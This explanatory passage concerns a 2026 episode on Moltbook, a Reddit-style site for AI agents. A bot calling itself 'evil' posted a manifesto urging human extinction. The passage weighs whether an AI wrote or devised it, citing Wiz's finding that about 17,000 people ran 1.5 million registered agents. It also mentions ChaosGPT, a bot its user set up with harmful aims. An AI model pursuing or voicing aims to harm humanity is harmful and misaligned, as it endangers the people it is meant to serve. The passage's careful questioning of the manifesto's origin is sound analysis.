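In January 2026, Moltbook again left people confused about who had given an AI its aims. Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents were supposed to write the posts. In *"Evil" AI bots plot "total human extinction" and the end of humanity*, Gwilliam (2026) reported that a self-described "evil" bot had published a manifesto there calling for the complete eradication of humanity. His article appeared in Dexerto, one of the first outlets to cover ChaosGPT.

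The site was advertised as a place where agents could talk "without direct human control". Even if that was accurate, people could still control an agent indirectly by giving it a name, a personality and a purpose, then letting it post by itself. ChaosGPT's user did roughly this, and when a bot introduces itself as evil, a person may well have told it to be.

A person could also post under an agent's name, because the site had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI, according to the security company Wiz, which had found the site's database exposed. Wiz reported in February that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 each.

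These findings mean that the manifesto's appearance on a site for agents was poor evidence that an AI had written it and no evidence that an AI had come up with the idea, though they don't show that a person wrote it. The text doesn't reveal its origin either, because it could have come from a human prankster, a model playing a villain, or a model that had reached the conclusion by itself.
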